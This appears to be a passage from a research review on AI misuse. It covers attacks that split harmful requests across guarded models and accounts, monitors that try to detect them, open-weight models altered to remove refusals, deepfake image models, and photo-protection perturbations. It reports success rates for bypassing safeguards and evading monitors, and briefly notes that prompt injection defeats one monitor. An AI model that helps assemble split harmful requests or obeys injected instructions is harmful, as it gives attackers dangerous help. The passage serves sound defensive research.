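The attacker in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It divided each question, sent the parts to a guarded model and chose a final answer from the replies, with at most twelve calls per question. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the newer of two splitting procedures with that from the best of four jailbreaks.

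| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting tasks worked far better than any jailbreak against GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best, and had a smaller but still clear advantage against o3. For the two Claude models and GPT-4o, the difference was within or close to the margin of error. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, a jailbreak worked better.

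However, GPT-5's rise from 1% to 51% overstates the uplift. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses everything scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The formula instead subtracts the unguarded model's rate, which was close to guessing, giving an uplift of roughly 25 percentage points. In a control experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered its own sub-questions and scored between 28% and 33%, which suggests that GPT-5's answers added slightly less, about 17 to 23 points.

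Not all of the sub-questions looked harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, but the answers they gave were enough to raise the score. Liao and colleagues found something similar with partial refusals, in which a model answers only part of a request. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the sub-questions, more than any other model they tested, yet its answers, once combined by an attacker, were still competitive with those of other models.

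As with the pairs that Jones and colleagues tested, uplift shrank when the unguarded model was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without that help, well above what the small model reached with GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but it had refused many of the questions, so its low starting score partly reflects its own safeguards. A benchmark of this kind stops being valid as open-weight models improve, because its questions no longer meet the first condition.

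The evidence is also narrow. Answering 50 multiple-choice questions correctly is very different from carrying out an attack. On a second set of 15 cybersecurity questions, the uplift was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

### Detecting split requests

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognise the requests. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Requests counted as harmful if they came from the refused questions, and as harmless if they came from WMDP questions that models answer. Both groups concern sensitive subjects, so they are harder to tell apart than harmful requests and everyday ones, such as asking for a recipe.

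Llama Guard 3, a free safety filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Split requests were still much harder to detect, even though this training favored the defender, who would not normally have samples of the attacker's requests.

The next monitor used a record of each user's past requests. It could not read hundreds at once, so it kept up to 30 that the filter had rated most suspicious and judged them as a group. Keeping the latest 30 instead would have let harmless requests push out the important ones. With the record, the trained Llama Guard's score rose only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79, while the score of Llama 3 70B, a larger and more general model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A detector apparently needs both the history and the ability to see how the requests fit together.

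Mixing in harmless requests raised false alarms for every detector. When one request in ten was harmful, a detector that judged requests singly and caught 90% of the harmful ones was right in 16% of its flags. When one in 400 was harmful, it was right in 0.4%. The monitor with a history held up much better, at between 13% and 19%, but that still means that more than four in five of its flags were wrong. (The paper labels these shares of wrong flags "false positive rates", a term that normally means the share of innocent cases flagged.)

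### What later studies found

Four studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how serious the problem is and whether monitoring can solve it.

DecompBench, the benchmark that Kothamasu and colleagues published in June, measures the attack without any monitor. Its tasks take place in a simulated company with databases, file storage and chat. The researchers gave seven AI agents each task whole and then as a series of subtasks, erasing the conversation after each subtask to imitate an attacker who changes accounts. The six agents that had refused most of the whole tasks refused only 6% to 17% of the split ones. They fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks, but between 43% and 68% of the split ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its rate of complete success rose from 16% to 32%.

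Splitting the tasks also changed why agents failed. Refusals accounted for about nine in ten failures on whole tasks among those six agents, but between 3% and 32% of failures on split tasks across all seven. In the other split-task failures, the agent tried and could not do the work. This is worrying for the future because developers are working hard to remove that kind of failure. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than their smaller relatives GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attribute to overthinking.

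Isak and Dressman, whose Magnet detector tracks what each user has obtained, reported more modest results in August. They ran nine models on two tasks, one involving phishing and one an improvised weapon, and counted a run as a success if it earned at least half the points on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when one message contained all the parts, 26% when the parts were sent one at a time in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part was sent in a new session. Splitting the tasks made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

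GPT-5.6 Sol completed at least 43% of the split tasks in DecompBench but earned no points on Isak and Dressman's weapon task, however they delivered it. The studies used different tasks and divided them differently. A language model split each DecompBench task, while experts wrote the two divisions for Magnet. A model's resistance on two tasks is thus a poor guide to its resistance on others, and neither study's average describes the risk of split requests in general.

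Isak and Dressman's detection results were encouraging. A detector that judged each session separately caught 45% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75%. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct.

In October, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reported even higher scores in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. On split requests, every configuration in their main results scored an AUC between 0.90 and 0.96. But AUC counts a flag anywhere in a conversation, even if it comes at a time when it isn't useful. So they also checked whether the first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it carried out the attacker's goal. It did in between 14% and 50% of harmful conversations. In most of the other harmful conversations that the monitors flagged, the first flag came too early.

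If a monitor has correctly guessed where a conversation is going, flagging it early prevents more harm. But a monitor that reacts to preparation will also interrupt people who are preparing for something innocent. Pramod and colleagues checked a sample of 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps, while one came before anything harmful at all. Still, the strict window probably makes the monitors look worse than they are. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the rates by 14 to 27 percentage points.

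The benchmark also includes prompt injection attacks, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent inside an email or web page instead of coming from the user. The monitor with the highest AUC on split requests, 0.96, scored 0.52 on these attacks, hardly better than guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions rather than the text it received performed well on both.

The most pessimistic result came in August from Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026). *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* studies what a monitor can achieve when the service cannot tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful program. The accounts may belong to three strangers with separate projects or to one person who will combine the parts. The service's records are the same in both cases, so any monitor that relies on those records must respond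 to both in the same way.

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that need 365 distinct functions between them, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. They required a monitor to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from the innocent ones and he has one attempt, the best possible monitor faces a straight-line trade-off:

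attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the average number of innocent requests for those functions that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In this dataset, D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the innocent requests. At the 1% limit, B is about 114, so even an ideal monitor would let 94% of attacks succeed.

Eight real monitors did no better in tests. Each either exceeded a limit or stopped almost no attacks. A ninth monitor, which was given the exact function each request provides, stopped every attack, but only by blocking more than a fifth of the innocent requests. A hypothetical monitor with information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked no innocent requests. Better understanding of the requests could not replace that information.

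The conclusion that no setting is acceptable depends on the limits chosen. The 1% limit applies only to innocent users who want the same functions as the attacker. If they send one in every thousand innocent requests, blocking 22% of theirs means refusing about one innocent request in 4,500. A service might accept that to prevent a grave harm, though the programmers affected would find it unreliable. The calculation also assumes a perfect key, which no real service has.

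### Accounts, false alarms and timing

The studies that tested monitors differ in three assumptions.

| Study | What links the attacker's requests | False alarms allowed | When a flag counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | One account | No fixed limit | Anywhere in the user's history |
| Isak and Dressman | One user ID | No fixed limit | Anywhere in the user's history |
| Pramod and colleagues | One complete conversation | 10% of harmless conversations | Between the first harmful commitment and the goal |
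| Sun and colleagues | Nothing reliable across accounts | 1% of requests for the same functions, 0.5% of others | Before the service releases the answer |

The first assumption explains most of the disagreement. The three studies with favourable detection results gave the monitor all of the attacker's requests already grouped together, whereas Sun and colleagues withheld this grouping. They accept that monitors can work when the grouping is accurate. In their own results, when innocent requests came repeatedly from recognisable accounts and the attacker's came from new ones, a monitor could stop every attack limited to one attempt while blocking only 0.8% of innocent requests. But when attackers could retry, 37% of attacks succeeded within two attempts and 92% within sixteen.

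A service can also try to link related requests itself. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026) describes a monitor that compares each new request with earlier ones from all users, groups those with related meanings and checks whether they form one attack. It caught more distributed attacks than a standard monitor and added little delay for most users. Yet when Sun and colleagues adapted the design to their own test, it stopped no attacks within the limits they set.

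Both findings make sense if the outcome depends on how many innocent people make similar requests. A cluster of related requests is good evidence of an attack when hardly anyone else would make them, but not when thousands of programmers do. Sun and colleagues' figures support this. When there was one innocent request for each attack request, the best of their monitors held a single-attempt attack to 40% success. When there were more than eleven, every monitor within the limits let at least 99% succeed. Grouping requests by content is therefore more promising for rare subjects than for everyday programming.

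It is hard to judge whether requests are related. Two parts of one scheme may share no words or topic, so a search for similar text can miss them. Liao and colleagues instead trained a small search model to find requests that serve the same purpose, and it did this better than much larger general-purpose ones.

A detector that scores well in the laboratory may still do poorly in practice because of false alarms. Isak and Dressman used a roughly balanced test set. If half of their 336 cases were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, would catch 75 attackers and flag about 36,000 innocent people. The real number of false flags would probably be lower, because some of the harmless test cases were failed attacks and looked more suspicious than ordinary conversations. But even a false-alarm rate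 a hundred times lower would produce about 360 false flags for 75 correct ones. The 10% false-alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allow would overwhelm human reviewers at this scale.

The third difference is timing, which determines how a flag can be used. Sun and colleagues require the monitor to act before the attacker receives the last part he needs, because a service cannot take back an answer. Magnet can still be useful after that point, since an investigator can close an account after an attack and look for similar ones, which might prevent later attacks.

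None of these studies contradicts DecompBench, whose agents carried out split tasks because nothing in the test kept a record of the earlier steps. But every step changed the same company's systems, so someone with access to them could have reconstructed the attack even though the agent could not. An attacker who only collects answers leaves no such shared evidence.

### The privacy cost of memory

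Every stateful monitor depends on a record of what people ask, and nearly all of those people are innocent. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested keeps a user's 30 most suspicious requests. For a crime novelist or a nurse, those are the questions that look worst out of context. Magnet stores only a list of yes-or-no entries after a model has read each session, which would reveal less in a leak. But it never deletes an entry, so someone who teaches staff to recognise phishing might gradually fill in the same entries as an attacker. Letting entries expire would protect the teacher, but it would also protect attackers who wait. Comparing requests across all accounts is more intrusive still, because it uses each person's activity to judge other users.

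Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and they measured how often monitors flag conversations in which the user gets nothing dangerous. They built conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most of the models they used as monitors, the versions that judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. Such a flag prevents no harm that the refusal hadn't already prevented, and a person may lose access or have a stranger read their messages because of it. Some of these people may still deserve attention, since they did ask for something harmful.

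The obvious response to unlinkable accounts is to make accounts harder to get. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, and cite the rules that require banks to know their customers. Sun and colleagues add reputation, usage limits and privacy-preserving credentials, which let people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are. All of these measures have drawbacks. Identity checks, for example, exclude people without the right documents and deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists' sources.

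Without some such link, a service that remembers its users still does most of the harm to privacy but stops mainly the attackers who stay on one account. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic disrupted a real espionage campaign partly by banning the accounts involved, and changing accounts takes an attacker time and money. This is a reasonable case for keeping limited records on the few subjects where a successful attack would be gravest and few innocent users ask, but a much weaker one for keeping everyone's full history, especially when the support for doing so is an AUC measured on attackers who did not try to hide.

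Requiring identity checks only for the most dangerous capabilities would limit the burden to people who request those capabilities. But the checks would still link accounts only within one company. As Kothamasu and colleagues point out, an attacker can send different subtasks to different models, and monitoring all those models together would require companies to pool their records of what users ask.

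## Open models altered after release

Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record for a monitor to examine, so he does not need to split his requests or change accounts. He can also alter the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, control access or withdraw the model.

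Developers still publish refusal rates for open-weight models, much as they do for closed ones, but these rates describe only the version tested, not copies altered after release. OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the released version scored zero on one set of long-answer biology questions because it refused to answer. They also trained a private copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy scored higher than human experts.

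### Why a refusal rate describes one version

Fine-tuning can train away a model's tendency to refuse. An add-on changes the model's output without changing the original file, so a test of the original model doesn't cover the combination. Filters are even easier to avoid, because anyone who downloads the model can leave them out.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tested whether they still refused harmful requests. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, with high scores for specific and convincing answers that complied with the request. They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective alteration, including five that researchers had trained to resist tampering. Most of these models were small, but preliminary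 tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

Even fine-tuning on harmless material made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Without any attack, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork may therefore end up with weaker safeguards than the developer reported.

Most attackers don't have to alter a model themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The platform bans models designed for breaking into systems, but a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for that. In October it took down one model marketed for offensive hacking but didn't explain why it had left similar ones up.

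### A test of 27 models

In a 2026 pilot test, a counter-terrorism organisation asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, questions about terrorist misuse and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The testers compared two altered open-weight models, which had no safeguards, with the standard versions.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it, so a program that checks only for a warning would count these answers as refusals. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

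Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful aim and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. Refusal rates also varied by subject, from about 80% in one well-known dangerous subject to about a third in several others.

The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest in the test alongside Anthropic's closed Claude models. But Falcon3's ranking applies only to the published version, which anyone can download and change.

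The organisation calls its figures lower bounds because the testers asked each question in a single message. They never followed up, tried again after a refusal or used a jailbreak, so the true rate of harmful help on these questions is probably higher. The averages are less informative about terrorist misuse in general, because the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed, and a different selection could have raised or lowered them. The two altered models also raise the averages slightly.

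### Checking whether the help is correct

A model that answers every question may answer many of them badly. When Hossain and colleagues chose alterations purely to maximise the harmfulness score, one model's accuracy on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Its harmfulness score was extremely high, but it had lost much of the ability that would make it useful to an attacker. They therefore required altered models to keep most of their general ability. The harmfulness score is still higher for convincing answers, which may be wrong.

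The same difficulty affects attempts to measure how much an open-weight model gains from a guarded one. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless outputs from a guarded model helped an open-weight model recover about 40% of the gap between its ability in a hazardous field and that of an unrestricted frontier model. The reliability of such a figure depends on the grading, so they compared two grading methods.

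Keyword grading counts how many expected technical terms appear in an answer. In comparative grading, a language model compares each main part of the answer with the same part of several reference answers. The researchers planted realistic errors in good answers to see whether the scores would fall. Keyword grading caught 10.5% of the errors and comparative grading caught 50.9%.

Human experts also judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more effective. Comparative grading agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Keyword grading agreed 75% of the time, hardly better than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer.

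Keyword grading can also penalise good work. When the researchers used it to grade published, expert-checked procedures on harmless subjects, the procedures scored about the same as the weaker open-weight model's answers and far below a stronger model's. Comparative grading ranked the published procedures first. It is the better method, but it still missed about half of the planted errors, and a single error can make a procedure useless. An evaluator who wants to know whether an altered model is dangerous, and not just whether it answers harmful requests, needs experts or practical tests to check at least some of the answers.

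### Image models of real people

Altered image models have already harmed people on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 model variants on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that uploaders had labelled as depicting a celebrity. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. The first appeared in November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

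Researchers looked more closely at 2,083 variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. They found that 96% depicted women, and they saw no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. Many labels and descriptions suggested a sexual purpose. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In surveys cited in the study, 15% of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

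These counts measure the availability of variants, not the number of images made with them. Someone who downloads a variant can make any number of images with it, or none. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and couldn't count variants that people shared privately.

Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban the model variants that could produce them. Moderators who followed the rules could therefore approve a file based on its sample pictures, whatever it later produced on someone's computer. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 14 months of public requests on Civitai in which users offered payment for material. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*, 86% of the requests for deepfakes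 were for an add-on.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The Oxford researchers amended their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), to welcome the decision and say that it would remove every variant they had analysed. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich later counted at least 50,000 deleted models.

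Civitai's ban did not affect copies that users had already downloaded. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to upload the deleted models to Hugging Face under uninformative names. More than a week after that article, the models were still there, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Reporters found 5,000 models, about a tenth of the number Civitai deleted, so the ban probably made most of the material harder to find.

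Hugging Face also hosts apps, called Spaces, that let people use a model without downloading it. The research group AI Forensics set up Spaces and recorded what users asked for. Its report *Unmoderated by Design* found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and most of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Of the sexual requests, 95% targeted women. The group also audited other people's Spaces and found signs of output moderation in only 3%. According to a letter to the company published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), none of the nearly 500 Spaces checked the text or pictures that users submitted. These safeguards are easier to add to a Space than to a downloaded model, because a Space runs on a service where the host can require a filter.

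### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make the safeguards in a model's parameters harder to remove. Some simulate tampering during training and adjust the model to withstand it. Researchers usually measure success by how many steps of further training an attacker needs to remove the safeguards. A step is one adjustment of the parameters after the model processes a small batch of text.

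Hossain and colleagues tested seven methods on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Four methods made almost no difference to the two models already trained as assistants. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general ability, cutting their scores on the knowledge test from 38–46% to 7–9%, and most of the harmfulness still returned after tampering. The seventh reduced one model's average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 and did nothing for the other two.

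The protections worked better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 steps and few harmful examples. After the researchers tuned one method for this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full attack, every protected model in that comparison scored at least 0.82. Such methods may be worth having against accidental damage or a careless attacker, but there is little reason to rely on them against a determined one.

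A review by Stephen Casper and colleagues found that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best defences last several hundred. Developers tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when designing it, so their tests, like single-model tests, can miss other attacks.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

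A developer can try to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, rather than teaching it to withhold that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it (a token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of a word). Earlier protections had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

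Later studies compared filtering with unlearning, in which developers try to erase knowledge a model has already learned. The table shows how much text on the removed subject a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues instead measured recovery by answers to test questions.

| Study | Protection | Text needed to undo it (million tokens) |
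|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Unlearning | 13 |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Strict filtering | 92 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | Not undone at about 300 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering | 0.10 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering with suppression | 2.09 |

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the effects of strict data filtering lasted seven times as long as those of unlearning. The advantage depends on how precisely developers filter. In the largest models in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the effects of removing whole documents lasted only one and a half times as long as those of unlearning, while the effects of removing individual tokens lasted thirteen times as long.

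In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of those documents at regular intervals during training to push the model away from predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion parameters, the protection lasted twenty times as long as with filtering alone. In their smallest model it lasted only three times as long, so the advantage may grow further with size. General ability hardly suffered, but the model did worse on biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep.

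The ratios within each study are more informative than the totals, which differ because the studies used different subjects, models and attackers. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, gave their attacker the most efficient training settings they could find. Even with the twentyfold gain, the stronger protection withstood training on only about twenty novels' worth of text, compared with about one novel's worth for filtering alone. At the speed of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, training on twenty novels' worth would take about seven minutes.

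That attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, whereas Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Nobody has shown that filtering would withstand an attack with that budget.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several sources of biological data when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without that reduction.

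Filtering also has a weakness that matters especially in chains, where another component can supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A second protection, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this problem, but no combination they tried held up when the models were both trained further and given such passages. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but weaker when the task requires combining many passages.

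Developers also cannot filter out abilities that honest users need, such as programming and persuasive writing, even though attackers can use them too.

### Worst-case tests before release

If safeguards can't survive alteration, a developer can at least measure what an altered model could do before releasing it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adopts the principle that an assessment of an open release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. The organisation that tested the 27 models has called for developers to try removing their own safeguards and publish the results. It knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had done so, but OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is an example.

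Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could gather specialist data and pay for extensive further training, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They took on this attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version of the model to refuse almost no harmful requests, and it kept its general ability. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

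The altered gpt-oss models still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model, overall. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could significantly help novices create known biological threats. Its safety advisers concluded that altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either. The biology version was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models, and that comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add, because the researchers had not given the rival models the same extra training.

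Testing a model after altering it as an attacker might gives much better evidence about an open release than a refusal rate does. The result is still a forecast, since attackers can use methods that nobody had invented when the developer ran the test. Such a test also leaves out combinations of models, and a pair can do better than either model alone. Wallace and colleagues tested an altered open-weight model and a version of o3 without refusals, which they used to estimate the most an attacker could get from a guarded model by jailbreaking it or splitting up requests. They did not measure what an attacker could do with both models.

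In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners, then released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. After that release, Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model. Stokel-Walker writes that in September Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could develop working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once researchers had removed its restrictions.

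## Image protections tested against one editor

People in photographs cannot control altered image models, but they can try to protect their own photos before publishing them. A protective perturbation builds the safeguard into the image file, so copies carry it too. The owner has to choose the perturbation before knowing which programs a stranger will use, but many tests have assumed that the stranger uses the program the designer expected.

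### How a protective perturbation works

Most AI image editors work on a compressed version of a picture rather than on its pixels. An encoder turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, the editor changes those numbers to follow the user's instruction, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can alter the compressed version a great deal. Security researchers have long studied this weakness as a threat. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many methods that use it to protect people instead.

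PhotoGuard, from 2023, is a simple example. In one version, the owner's software runs the photo and a target, such as a plain grey image, through the surrogate editor's encoder. It calculates which small pixel changes would bring the photo's compressed version closer to the target's, then applies them, trimming any that exceed a set limit. After many repetitions, the photo still looks the same to people, but the editor starts from something close to a grey rectangle, so its edits go badly wrong.

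The limit controls how visible the changes are. Several of the studies described below let each colour value change by up to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6%. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Qichen Zhao and colleagues report that protections at this limit distorted the photos significantly, and that the limit is at the upper end of realistic use. When they halved the limit, all six protections they tested became weaker.

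### The condition a protection has to meet

Zhang and colleagues put the owner's goal into mathematical form. The owner applies a protection T to a photo x and publishes the result, x̃ = T(x). Two conditions then have to hold:

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε and F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

In the condition on the left, d measures the visible difference between the two photos, and ε is the limit on that difference. In the condition on the right, g is any processing of the published file before it is edited, F is the unwanted editing program, and y is the picture its user wants. The protection works if F fails to produce y even after g is applied.

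The owner chooses T once. Other people choose g and F later, and they can try again as often as they like. The condition therefore has to hold for every combination of processing and editor that someone might plausibly use. A single-editor test checks something much weaker:

F₀(x̃) ≠ y

Here F₀ is the surrogate editor, and the formula omits the processing term g. With ten plausible editors and ten plausible kinds of processing, a full test would have 110 cases, counting unprocessed files. A test on one editor without processing would cover one of them.

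Zhang and colleagues expect the approach to remain viable in the long run because more than a decade of new designs has not removed the underlying weakness from AI models. They may well be right that somebody could find a perturbation that works on each new editor, but the owner needs the one already in her photo to work. An attacker trying to fool a model can adjust his attempt until it succeeds, whereas the owner gets one attempt, made in advance, against programs that may not exist yet.

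### Regions, resolution and fine detail

Segmenters, resizing and upscalers each undermine a different assumption in the design.

A segmenter affects which part of a photo the editor changes. Many edits redraw only a chosen region, such as everything around a person's face, so the designer of a protection has to assume an outline for that region. In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested six protections with the outlines used to design them and with new ones. The protections scored between 26% and 54% lower with the new outlines on a standard measure of how badly the edits went wrong. A segmenter can also cut a person out of a photo, which discards any perturbation in the background.

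Resizing a photo can weaken the perturbation that protects it. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the photos people share typically have 10 to 30 million pixels, and that editors first shrink them to between 0.25 and 4 million. Shrinking the width and height by a factor of s merges about s² old pixels into each new one. A perturbation that varies randomly from pixel to pixel largely averages out, keeping only 1/s² of its energy. Depending on the editor, a 12-megapixel photo may shrink by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1, which would leave 35% to 2% of the perturbation's original energy.

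Measurements on smaller photos agree with this. Guo and colleagues compared edits of protected photos with edits of the same photos without protection, using LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. A perturbation computed at full size changed the edits by 0.157 when the photo stayed at that size, 0.077 when it was shrunk to half its width, and 0.044 at a third.

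Much of a typical perturbation is fine detail, which an upscaler may replace with detail it generates. Robert Hönig and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple processing, including upscaling, could weaken Glaze and Mist, two tools that artists used to keep AI models from imitating their style. Later designers started from this result, and Kim and colleagues cite it as a reason for their method.

Researchers use "purification" to mean processing that weakens or removes a perturbation, whether or not anyone intends it. A website that shrinks every upload to save space may purify protected photos without anyone there knowing the photos were protected.

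### The same edits with and without processing

Zhao and colleagues measured how much each of these changes matters. They took six protections, all designed against Stable Diffusion 1.5, and ran 2,100 editing tasks on pictures of celebrities, objects and animals. They tested three conditions: editing with the surrogate editor, editing with a different one, and processing the picture before editing it.

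The researchers compared each edit of a protected photo with the same edit of the unprotected photo. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two pictures pixel by pixel, and each 3-decibel increase means the average squared difference is about half as large. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures using features that an image-recognition model finds in them, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. A high PSNR and a low FID are bad for the photo's owner, because they mean the protection barely changed the edit.

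The table gives the FID scores, rounded. The processing in the last two columns is the most effective kind they tested.

| Protection | Same editor | Different editor | Processing, then same editor | Processing, then different editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 60 | 56 | 25 | 23 |
| AdvPaint | 79 | 67 | 21 | 20 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53 | 46 | 20 | 19 |
| Mist | 72 | 68 | 30 | 28 |
| PhotoGuard | 70 | 67 | 34 | 31 |
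| SDS | 43 | 41 | 22 | 21 |
| No protection | – | – | 19 | 19 |

Changing the editor alone made little difference, but this was an easy test because the second editor, Stable Diffusion 2.0, was a later version of the surrogate. Processing the picture before editing had a large effect, raising PSNR by about 3 to 6 decibels and cutting FID by roughly 50 to 70%.

The bottom row shows how little protection remained. An unprotected photo scores 19 after processing, because processing alters a photo slightly even when there is no perturbation to remove. AdvPaint, DiffusionGuard and SDS ended within three points of that score, so they had almost no effect left. PhotoGuard and Mist kept more of their effect, but less than half.

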